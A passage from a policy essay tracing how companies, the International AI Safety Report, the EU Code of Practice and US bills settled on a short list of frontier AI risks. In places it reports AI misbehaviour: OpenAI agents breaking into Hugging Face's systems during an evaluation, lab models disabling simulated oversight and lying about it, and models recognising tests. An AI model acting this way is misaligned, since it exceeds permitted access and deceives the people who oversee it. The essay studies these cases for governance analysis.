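A threshold can also move while its heading stays put. The trial version of OpenAI's framework reserved the top cyber level for a model that could write working attacks on previously unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any imaginable model could do. The top tier in the Frontier Governance Framework requires this only "in many hardened real-world critical systems". (In both texts, a model can also qualify by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a single high-level instruction.)

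Thresholds also matter only to the extent that they affect companies' decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which reviewed twelve companies' policies, found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do.

### How much agreement is a consensus?

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in June 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a report that month, the Forum said that "consensus is emerging" on three domains, CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and "advanced autonomous behavior", but it did not include manipulation.

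Every member's framework covered at least two of the three domains, a modest standard that let a company omit one and still be part of the consensus. These companies had also written the frameworks themselves and had been reading each other's work. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, links to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

The report is more useful on why companies choose these risks. A risk suits a frontier safety framework, in the Forum's view, if it has four features:

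- The model adds danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines already allow.
- The harm could be severe and large, on the order of tens of billions of dollars in economic damage, for example.
- There is a credible path to it, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible once it starts, typically without enough warning to respond.

The Forum adds that countries generally recognise these dangers, while culture may affect how people see other risks from AI. It is reasonable to reserve a company's strictest procedures, including a halt to development, for harms that nobody could repair afterwards. But from the start, the criteria made some kinds of harm more likely to qualify than others. A slow decline in the quality of news could do enormous damage and still might not meet the fourth criterion, because people would have years to notice it.

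OpenAI's five tests are close to the Forum's four but add an important one, measurability. This may help explain why its safeguards are mainly against biological and chemical threats, even though the legal heading includes all four kinds of CBRN weapon and nuclear weapons are about as severe as a harm can be. OpenAI notes that much of the relevant nuclear knowledge is secret and that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". It also points to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. It gives priority to biological evaluations because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

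### Automated AI research

If an AI system could do the work of AI researchers, AI progress might become much faster. Shevlane and colleagues included "AI development" in their 2023 list of dangerous capabilities. Governments did little with the idea, but companies took it more seriously. Google DeepMind made machine learning research a domain of its first framework, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, and OpenAI made self-improvement one of its three tracked categories in April 2025.

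Faster AI research is an odd item to list beside biological weapons because it isn't itself a harm. Companies track it mainly because it could make every other danger arrive faster than people can prepare. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that rapid advances could outpace its "ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". In its current policy, it adds that fast progress in fields such as weapons development, robotics and AI itself could upset the global balance of power. Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because that is easier to assess than the other fields. The Frontier Model Forum gives much the same reason about speed but lists the risk under autonomous behaviour, while OpenAI lists it under loss of control in its legal document.

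Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If progress doubled in speed, twice as much would change between reports, and a model might pass a biological threshold well before the company had planned for it.

California's SB 53 does not include automated research in its closed definition of catastrophic risk. A model that did all the work of a company's research department would cross Anthropic's threshold without helping anyone build a weapon, committing a crime or escaping control. There is a fair argument for leaving automated research out, since a statute that defines catastrophe by deaths and property damage needs harms that a court can count, and faster research also brings cures and cheaper energy. The law will apply if automated research leads to a listed harm, but the companies track it because there may be little time left to act by then.

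The threshold has also been very hard to write. Anthropic now considers it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers it crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed squares the yearly gain, so if a normal year brings as much improvement as a ninefold increase in effective computing power, a year at double speed brings as much as an 81-fold increase.

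In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified how it would treat a situation in which progress would have slowed sharply without AI help but stays constant with it. AI is then making a dramatic difference, but Anthropic would not count this as the second case because nothing suggests that progress is about to accelerate out of control. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

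From March 2025, Anthropic also had a threshold that was easier to reach, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not reach it, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later the company rewrote its policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. It looks as if Anthropic removed the threshold just as its models were about to reach it. However, the threshold for misaligned systems covers some of the same danger, because it applies to models used heavily inside AI companies, and Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for each clearly more capable model.

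### What changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from February 2026, changed the list of risks much less than it changed what the company does when a model reaches a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This argument has some force, but any company in a race could make it.

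Two promises to delay remain. One applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, and the other if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. So the one tracked category without a counterpart in SB 53 is also the one on which Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend. (The company says it remains free to pause in other cases.)

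The categories changed less. The CBRN thresholds narrowed to chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment has its own threshold. Cyber offence is still missing, which is surprising because the company's proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026), includes "offensive cyber operations" among four risks that developers should have to test for.

At OpenAI, the pressure for change came from cyber offence. In July 2026, during an evaluation, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules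 post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also made close monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20% more computing power, and began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework.

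These measures concern how OpenAI watches and contains its models, and the August announcements did not include a new list of categories. But the incident suggests a problem with the old list. Agents that break into another company's systems without being told to fit both cyber offence and loss of control, and of the two, the 2025 framework tracks only cyber offence as its own category.

Anthropic and OpenAI each now have a second document for legal purposes, with a different list of risks. Anthropic's framework for SB 53 covers cyber offence, all four kinds of CBRN weapon, sabotage and loss of control. Its main policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the phrase's "plain meaning" and leaves the statutory definition to separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same four headings as the EU Code of Practice, including harmful manipulation. The Code requires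 companies to set measurable tiers for all four, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and gives no tiers for it in the public text.

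## 2024–2026: the wider list in the International AI Safety Report

While AI companies were drawing up their own lists, a group of scientists was writing a wider one for governments. The countries at Bletchley had asked for a report on the science of AI risk, and Yoshua Bengio has led three versions of it. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed shortly before a summit in Paris, and the second came out in February 2026, ahead of one in India. All three cover the short list, except for nuclear and radiological weapons, and also cover harms that laws on frontier models mostly omit, such as lost jobs.

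### Who writes it

The number of experts involved grew from 75 for the interim report to 96 and then to more than 100. A team of just over 30 people wrote the latest edition. Senior researchers, companies and civil society groups commented on drafts, as did a panel of experts nominated by about 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The British government helps run the project through its AI Security Institute, but it agreed to give the scientists complete independence. The Report makes no policy recommendations.

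The Report probably owes much of its influence with governments to this process, because a minister who relies on it knows that an expert from their own country may have had the chance to correct it. China has had a nominee on all three panels. The United States had one, from the Department of Commerce, on the first two, but it is not on the 2026 edition's list of nominating countries, which may be incomplete.

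The process does not bind anyone. Each edition has a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of its chair or the governments involved. The companies whose models the report discusses also review the drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI reviewed the second.

### From thirteen risks to eight

The Report sorts risks by how the harm comes about. In malicious use, somebody deliberately uses a model to do harm. Malfunctions are harms a model causes that nobody intended. Systemic risks, in the Report's sense, come from widespread use, even if each model works properly. The Report therefore groups loss of control with ordinary errors, whereas frontier AI laws usually group it with weapons.

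| Heading | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
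| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Dual-use science | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality | Reliability | Reliability |
| Malfunctions | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | No section |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market | Labour market | Labour market |
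| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global divide in AI research and development | No section |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| Systemic risks | Environment | Environment | No section |
| Systemic risks | Privacy | Privacy | No section |
| Systemic risks | Copyright | Copyright | No section |
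| Systemic risks | No section | No section | Human autonomy |

The first revision changed little. It replaced "dual-use science", meaning research that can serve good or harmful ends, with biological and chemical attacks, and added a section on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bengio explains that the writers wanted more scientific rigour and a structure more useful to policymakers.

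The 2026 edition cut the list from thirteen risks to eight. After what Bengio calls "extensive consultation", he and his colleagues limited the Report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that careful analysis is most valuable where scientific understanding is thinnest, and that other bodies, such as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, can cover the broader effects. The British government used much the same argument in 2023 to narrow the agenda at Bletchley, and the 2026 edition cites the Bletchley Declaration when explaining its focus.

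A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the narrower scope excludes. It does not mention the global divide or market concentration, but the report still covers parts of both. The chapter on labour markets discusses inequality between countries, and the chapter on challenges for policymakers warns that many sectors depend on a few models, so a single fault could spread through all of them.

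The cut removed some of the best-documented harms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summarises how the first full edition graded its evidence. The evidence was clear for scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations. It was growing but unclear for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. The 2026 edition has no section on bias or privacy, but keeps everything in the second group. That makes sense for scientists trying to reduce uncertainty, but lawmakers have no reason to ignore a harm just because researchers already understand it.

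The one new entry, human autonomy, concerns people's ability to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. It also partly covers "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually hand decisions over to AI. The chapter on loss of control now covers only "active" cases, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control. The British discussion paper of 2023 had treated both as loss of control.

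*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a system safety response to the first full edition, criticizes the report's categories, arguing that reliability is related to safety but distinct from it. A model that reliably did whatever a fraudster asked would still be dangerous.

### How sure the writers are about the short list

The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, so its judgements describe the models of that time.

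The International AI Safety Report assesses only the biological and chemical parts of CBRN. Bengio and colleagues are fairly confident that models have relevant knowledge. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. They are much less sure how much this knowledge helps an attacker, who still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. In one recent study, models without safeguards gave people substantially more help than the internet alone, but earlier studies found little or no effect. Researchers usually have to use harmless stand-in tasks, because a realistic test could break national security laws or weapons treaties.

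The evidence on cyber offence comes partly from real attacks. The International AI Safety Report finds "strong evidence" that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. It is still unclear whether AI has made attacks more frequent or severe overall, since a rise in recorded attacks could also reflect better detection. The report also found no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish, but that finding needs rechecking after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

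Most of the evidence on loss of control comes from laboratories. The International AI Safety Report argues that a severe case would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. It judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but showed early signs of them. When told to pursue a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight and then lied about it. Leading models now sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Models could not yet reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power. Experts disagree widely about loss of control, with some finding such scenarios implausible and others thinking human extinction is possible.

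Experiments on manipulation show that AI systems can often change people's views at least as well as non-expert humans can, but there is much less evidence of large effects outside the laboratory. AI companies that investigated influence operations found little sign that many people had shared the content, and only around 1% of the material flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. The chapter also covers unintended harm, such as dependence on a chatbot built to keep users engaged, which fits awkwardly under the heading of malicious use.

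### Labour markets and human autonomy

The International AI Safety Report estimates that AI could affect tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. These figures measure exposure and do not forecast job losses. Studies from the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, though others found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Economists disagree about what comes next, mainly because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

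The evidence on autonomy is newer and more mixed. After several months of working with AI, doctors in one clinical study had become about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Some studies link heavy use of AI companions (chatbots designed for emotional engagement) to greater loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. Researchers have few long-term studies and no agreed definition of autonomy in this setting. The International AI Safety Report calls the idea that many small losses could add up to a wider social breakdown "highly speculative".

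Frontier AI laws include loss of control but mostly leave out jobs. Weak evidence doesn't explain this, because researchers can already measure employment, whereas the severe forms of loss of control have never happened. A lawmaker could still put loss of control first on grounds of severity, because the worst case would be irreversible.

### What company frameworks cover

Bengio and colleagues also compare the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies. Most focus on CBRN weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority cover other risks. Nvidia includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes illegal discrimination and child sexual exploitation. Three companies (Google, Nvidia and G42, which is based in the United Arab Emirates) list some form of manipulation. None of the twelve lists effects on employment or human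 autonomy as a risk category.

The comparison predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, but the overall pattern matches the agreement the Frontier Model Forum described in 2025. The writers note that prominent risks such as unlawful surveillance and nonconsensual sexual images receive less emphasis.

They also suggest a practical reason why systemic risks fit these frameworks badly. Companies increasingly rely on several layers of safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. These layers mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe, which a filter can block. They may do less against systemic risks, such as thousands of firms hiring fewer graduates, which no filter on a single model can prevent.

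### Did the Report spread the short list?

Judging by the dates, the Report probably did not create the short list. President Biden's executive order already included three of the four domains before the Bletchley summit commissioned the Report, and the best-known developers had published their first frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both date from 2025, when the latest edition of the Report still listed thirteen risks. The Report moved closer to the short list only in 2026, when it went from thirteen entries to eight and still included all four domains.

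The International AI Safety Report could still have helped to spread a list that others had written, and California offers a test of this. In September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on governing AI. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, builds "directly upon" the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bommasani and colleagues draw on that edition's account of what models can do, reproduce its three risk headings, and list bias, privacy, copyright and market concentration along with weapons and cyberattacks. They then narrow the list themselves, setting aside labour and the environment as outside their remit.

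To argue that the danger has grown since the veto, they rely mainly on company documents. OpenAI had rated its risk levels "Medium" for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy. Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them, and a Google model had reached an early warning level for cyberattacks. These examples follow the companies' own risk categories, which are close to the short list. At least in this case, the companies seem to have done more than the Report to direct attention to those few domains.

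The two reports are also less independent than they look. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the California report's lead writers, both belonged to the international report's writing group, Bommasani for all three editions and Singer for the 2026 edition. Bengio reviewed the California draft. A citation between the reports shows that material passed between them, but partly through people who already worked on both.

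The Report's clearest contribution in California was its description of an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may leave society unprepared. Bommasani and colleagues quote this passage at length to support public disclosure, access for outside researchers and the reporting of harmful incidents. SB 53, which followed three months later, also requires public disclosure and incident reports. These requirements match the two reports' ideas much more closely than the statute's closed list matches the Report's thirteen risks, though this does not prove that the drafters took the ideas from either report.

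## 2024–2025: how the EU settled on four systemic risks

The EU began with a very broad legal description of AI risk and ended with a short list. Its AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. A group of independent experts wrote the safety part of the code in nine months. Their first draft listed six systemic risks, the second listed five, and the third draft and the final text listed four.

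### The definition they had to work from

Two of the three conditions in Article 3(65) of the Act are broad. A systemic risk must be able to spread at scale, and it must affect the Union market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The condition that a risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models can be much stricter, because Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a danger that older and weaker models also pose isn't systemic, however serious it is. On a looser reading, it still counts if the most advanced models make it much worse.

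Recital 110 fits the looser reading better. Its examples go well beyond the short list and include bias that puts individuals, communities or societies at risk. Weak models can be biased too, so "specific to" can hardly mean "found only in" if bias is one of the examples. But recitals aren't binding, so the Code's drafters had to decide how much weight to give this one.

### November 2024: six risks

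The AI Office chose the chairs of the drafting groups. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the one on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, who had led the Bletchley discussion of AI's effects on society, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. Rishi Bommasani, later a lead writer of the California report, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

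CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the first draft to 14 November 2024. According to Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it listed these types of systemic risk:

- offensive cyber capabilities;
- help with CBRN attacks;
- inability to control powerful autonomous models;
- automated use of AI for research and development;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation;
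- large-scale illegal discrimination.

The short list already appears here, along with automated research and discrimination. Companies were adding automated research to their own frameworks at about the same time. Discrimination had appeared in many of the official texts of 2023 but in few company frameworks.

The manipulation entry was also broader than it later became. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI Code* lists election interference, loss of trust in the media, and "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge" as examples. The last is an epistemic risk that can arise without anyone trying to deceive. If millions of people get the same simplified answer from the same model, public knowledge may become narrower.

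At this stage the EU AI Office was open to a longer list. It asked in its feedback form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which risks "should be prioritised for addition to the main taxonomy" and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Participants had two weeks to reply and 500 characters for each of these answers. The list became shorter after the office received 354 submissions on the draft.

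Hugging Face, which serves many small and open-source developers, objected to the list from the start. In *EU AI Act* (2024), it called CBRN risks a remote concern and argued that persuasion depends too much on context to assess in a model alone, and that loss of control had no clear definition. It considered cyber offence and discrimination better grounded, but doubted that developers could measure them without knowing how people would use the model.

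Hugging Face thought the list left out the main danger. It expected most large-scale harm to come unintentionally, from companies deploying immature AI too widely. For instance, AI-written code might fail and cause a global outage like the one that began at the security firm CrowdStrike, or a model might summarise people's histories so badly that they lose their unemployment benefits.

Hugging Face also suggested that the drafters chose these risks because large developers already had safety frameworks for them and would accept them more readily than anything new. The company had its own interest in the matter, since small developers can't easily afford elaborate tests for unlikely disasters. Its view of loss of control as speculative is also harder to defend now, given what OpenAI's agents did to OpenAI's own systems in July 2026. But its point about accidents still holds, because major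 accidents and disruption of critical sectors are prominent examples in Recital 110 and neither has ever had an entry on the Code's main list.

### December 2024: five risks and a set of criteria

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has the clearest account of how the chairs chose their risks. They started from the conditions in Article 3(65). Then they considered whether a harm could happen fast, set off other harms, be hard to reverse, or let a few people cause great damage. Finally, they applied three practical criteria:

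- The risk is "sufficiently recognised in major international frameworks", such as the G7 code, the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, and work by the UN and the OECD.
- Developers of models can meaningfully assess it, even if they can't always reduce it.
- Somebody has already shown that at least parts of it can be assessed.

These criteria are direct evidence of how the short list spread. A danger was more likely to enter the EU's list if it was already on other lists and if companies or researchers had tests for it. That is a sensible way to write duties that companies can carry out, but it means the EU list doesn't independently confirm that the G7 and the companies had picked the right dangers.

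The same criteria would have favoured listing discrimination, though. Both the G7 code and the interim report cover bias, and researchers had been testing models for it long before they tested for help with biological weapons. Discrimination was still on the list in December, in an entry that covered "model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination" but not intentional misuse. As examples, the entry said that organisations might use a model widely in high-stakes automated decisions, or developers might build on it and end up "transferring illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems".

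In this draft, the chairs moved automated AI research from its own entry into a category called "loss of human oversight", noting that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". Hugging Face had made a similar complaint about the item. But the move changed what companies have to worry about. Anthropic and others track automated research mainly because it could make research faster. The EU's final text treats models that autonomously create or improve other models as a possible cause of loss of control. A model that doubled the speed of research while following its developers' instructions would not fit that entry well.

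The second draft also had a longer list of additional risks for companies to consider, including privacy, the environment, "single points of failures" caused by reliance on a few models, and human agency. The last two were gone by March. In 2026, the International AI Safety Report covered human agency in a new section on human autonomy.

### March 2025: four risks

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination from the main list to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", together with privacy, free expression, child sexual abuse material and harm to democratic processes. A company had to consider one of these risks only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

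The chairs explained that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to those capabilities, which is the strict reading of Article 3(65). They also called some of the dropped risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", and they listed the Act's chapters on AI systems, the data protection regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

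They also explained that the rest of the Code left room for additional risks, to avoid "locking in an inappropriately small set of systemic risks".

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Cyber offence | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list, as "loss of human oversight" | Main list | Main list |
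| Manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Automated AI research | Main list | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | Main list | Optional | Example to consider |

Every version listed manipulation, but the definition changed. In December it included "harmful distortions of public discourse, knowledge and behaviour". By March it meant distorting people's behaviour so that they take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", with significant harm on a large scale. The final text brought back beliefs, but not public discourse or knowledge. The focus had moved from a society's knowledge to what someone does to the people they target. An evaluator can test for this kind of manipulation in conversations with a single model, which probably made the entry easier to work with, but the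 entry no longer covered harm that occurs without a manipulator.

### Who should deal with harm to fundamental rights?

The digital rights group CDT made a detailed objection to the March draft in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that the strict reading adds a requirement that isn't in the Act. Under that reading, a model must be powerful enough to fall under the rules, and each of its risks must also be specific to its most advanced capabilities. CDT thought scale should count as well, because thousands of products may rely on one model.

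CDT found support elsewhere in the Act, which requires developers to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission can also write its own rules if technical standards fail to adequately address those rights. CDT found it "perplexing" that the same failure would be acceptable in the Code. This is a good argument that lawmakers cared about rights, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a company can be required to report a harm without being required to test for it in advance.

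CDT also called the Code a global outlier because the 2025 International AI Safety Report classed privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks. That is only partly right, since the Report uses "systemic" in a different sense. The March draft was also quite ordinary compared with the companies' own frameworks, which had never covered rights in much depth.

The dispute is most interesting on the question of whether other laws do the job. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool for sorting job applications on top of a large general-purpose model, and the model marks people down for their dialect. The Act calls such a firm a downstream provider. On CDT's reading of the law, the firm's duties have several holes:

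- If the tool doesn't count as high-risk or raise a transparency problem, the Act adds no protection at all.
- If it is high-risk, the firm must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce by designing its own tool differently or providing technical information. It can't redesign the model.
- The duty to examine training data for bias has force only if the same company made both the model and the tool.
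- A full assessment of the effects on fundamental rights is compulsory only for public authorities and some private bodies.

The other laws on the chairs' list have gaps too. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines, so they don't cover a company that only makes models. The Digital Markets Act applies only to designated "gatekeepers" and doesn't require them to assess fundamental rights. Whether the GDPR applies to a given model has to be judged case by case.

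There is still a practical case for leaving the protection of rights to downstream providers. The recruitment firm knows who the applicants are, what the job requires and which discrimination laws apply. A model's developer can't test every possible use, and a bias that ruins a hiring tool may do little harm in a program that writes recipes. If the firm can find and fix the bias in its own product, the duty should fall on the firm.

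The argument is much weaker when the bias is in the model. Every firm that builds on the model inherits the bias, as the chairs themselves had pointed out in December. A firm can test for the bias and choose another model, but it can't repair the original. It may not know where to look, because the March draft required developers to document how they detect bias but not to share that documentation with the firms downstream. CDT concluded that the draft placed "the entirety of the burden" on those firms.

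For each risk on the main list, the Code required a company to define a level it would consider unacceptable, so that a bad enough result could stop a release. Once discrimination was moved off that list, this requirement no longer applied to it. Outside assessors were also unlikely to bring discrimination back into the assessment, since they had to assess only the risks that the company had selected.

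### The final text: four specified risks and a search for others

The Act had called for a finished Code by 2 May 2025, but the final version came out in July. Its Safety and Security chapter combines the four "specified systemic risks" with a search for others. The final definitions in the European Commission's text differ somewhat from the drafts:

- CBRN includes accidents, whereas the December draft had covered only attacks.
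- Loss of control now requires only that humans can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The March definition had also required that this might lead to large-scale threats or to another systemic risk.
- Cyber offence means enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". The final version added the phrase about lower "barriers to entry for malicious actors" that the weapons entry already had, and that goes back to the White House commitments of 2023.
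- Harmful manipulation means enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

To find a fifth risk, a company works through three steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose and that might be systemic. It must draw on the examples in Appendix 1, which include non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health and concentration of power. It must also consider incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and information from the AI Office or the EU's scientific panel of independent experts.
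2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. Three characteristics are essential, and they are the three conditions in Article 3(65). Six others count in favour, including whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities or reach, and whether it is hard to reverse.
3. It decides which of the risks on its list are systemic, writes scenarios for them, and assesses them along with the specified four.

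Discrimination, for instance, is among the examples, so a company has to consider it, a firmer requirement than the March draft's "potential consideration". CDT had cited research in which larger models showed more prejudice against African-American English even as they got better at understanding it. If that finding holds for a new model, the risk grows with capability and, because the model has millions of users, affects more people.

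But both of these are only contributing characteristics. The risk must still be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and a company could reply that small models produce prejudiced output too. It could then stop at the second step without breaking the Code, while a company that took the looser view could continue to the third step with the same evidence. Adding reach to the criteria therefore met only part of CDT's objection.

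A company that wants to do as little as possible can therefore treat the list as having only four risks. The Code offers some protection against this. Its recitals call for interpreting it in light of its purpose, and for good faith where Appendix 1 is in doubt. Following the Code also isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. If a risk is being neglected, the AI Office could publish information about it, which companies would then have to consider in the first step.

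### After the Code

The four risks quickly became headings for companies to fill in. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, an example policy written for a hypothetical developer, was based mainly on the March draft and has a heading for each risk. A later version, METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), came out within weeks after the final text.

The Code seems to have changed how companies treat manipulation more than how they treat the other risks. OpenAI had just dropped persuasion from its main framework, but it included manipulation in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it wrote for legal purposes. Google DeepMind added manipulation two months after the Code came out. That timing is consistent with the Code having influenced the company, though it may have had other reasons.

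Whether the list grows depends largely on how the Commission reads "specific to". The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026, so its reading now matters more than the drafters'. In a statement that accompanies the text in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs had urged it to take the strict view and declare that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

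The chairs were concerned about which companies the rules would cover. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but expected hundreds of models to pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. The strict reading would spare smaller developers rules that the chairs had never meant for them, but it would also rule out most candidates for a fifth risk at the largest companies. Raising the threshold, which the chairs also suggested, would help the smaller developers without that side effect.

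The chairs also wanted regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, and a much larger AI Office, with 100 people in its AI safety unit. They warned that it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier of AI and work out what they meant for the office. Staffing matters for the list because the AI Office is the main outside check on a company's search for further risks. Companies have to publish so little that one could already have reported a fifth risk to the office without the public knowing.

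## 2024–2026: one legal definition passes between US bills

In the United States, the short list became law through one definition that legislators copied from bill to bill. California enacted it in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted it almost word for word, and a federal bill from July 2026 uses it with a few changes. The EU's Code requires companies to look for risks beyond the four it specifies, but the American definition comes with no such requirement, so its exact wording matters a great deal.

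### SB 1047 and its catch-all

California's first attempt, SB 1047, used a different term, "critical harm". It passed both houses in August 2024, and the text is in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). A model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm in four ways:

- Someone creates or uses a CBRN weapon and causes mass casualties.
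- A model carries out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives "precise instructions" for them, and the result is mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.
- A model acting with limited human oversight does something that would be a crime if a human did it, with harm on the same scale.
- The model leads to "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

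The fourth entry made the list open-ended. It might have covered the poisoning of a city's water supply through a model's bad advice, even though nobody had attacked anything. Biased hiring would still have been hard to fit under public safety and security. But developers could not be sure what the entry covered, or how many casualties counted as "mass casualties", because the bill set no number. This uncertainty mattered because the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm.

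SB 1047 did not list loss of control as a separate critical harm. It addressed the risk by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to report incidents, such as a model acting without a user's request, that raised the risk of a critical harm.

Manipulation was missing too, although legislators had heard about it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 2024 hearing, opens with a statement by current and former employees of AI companies. They list serious risks including entrenched inequality, "manipulation and misinformation" and loss of control. None of these three became a critical harm in the final bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

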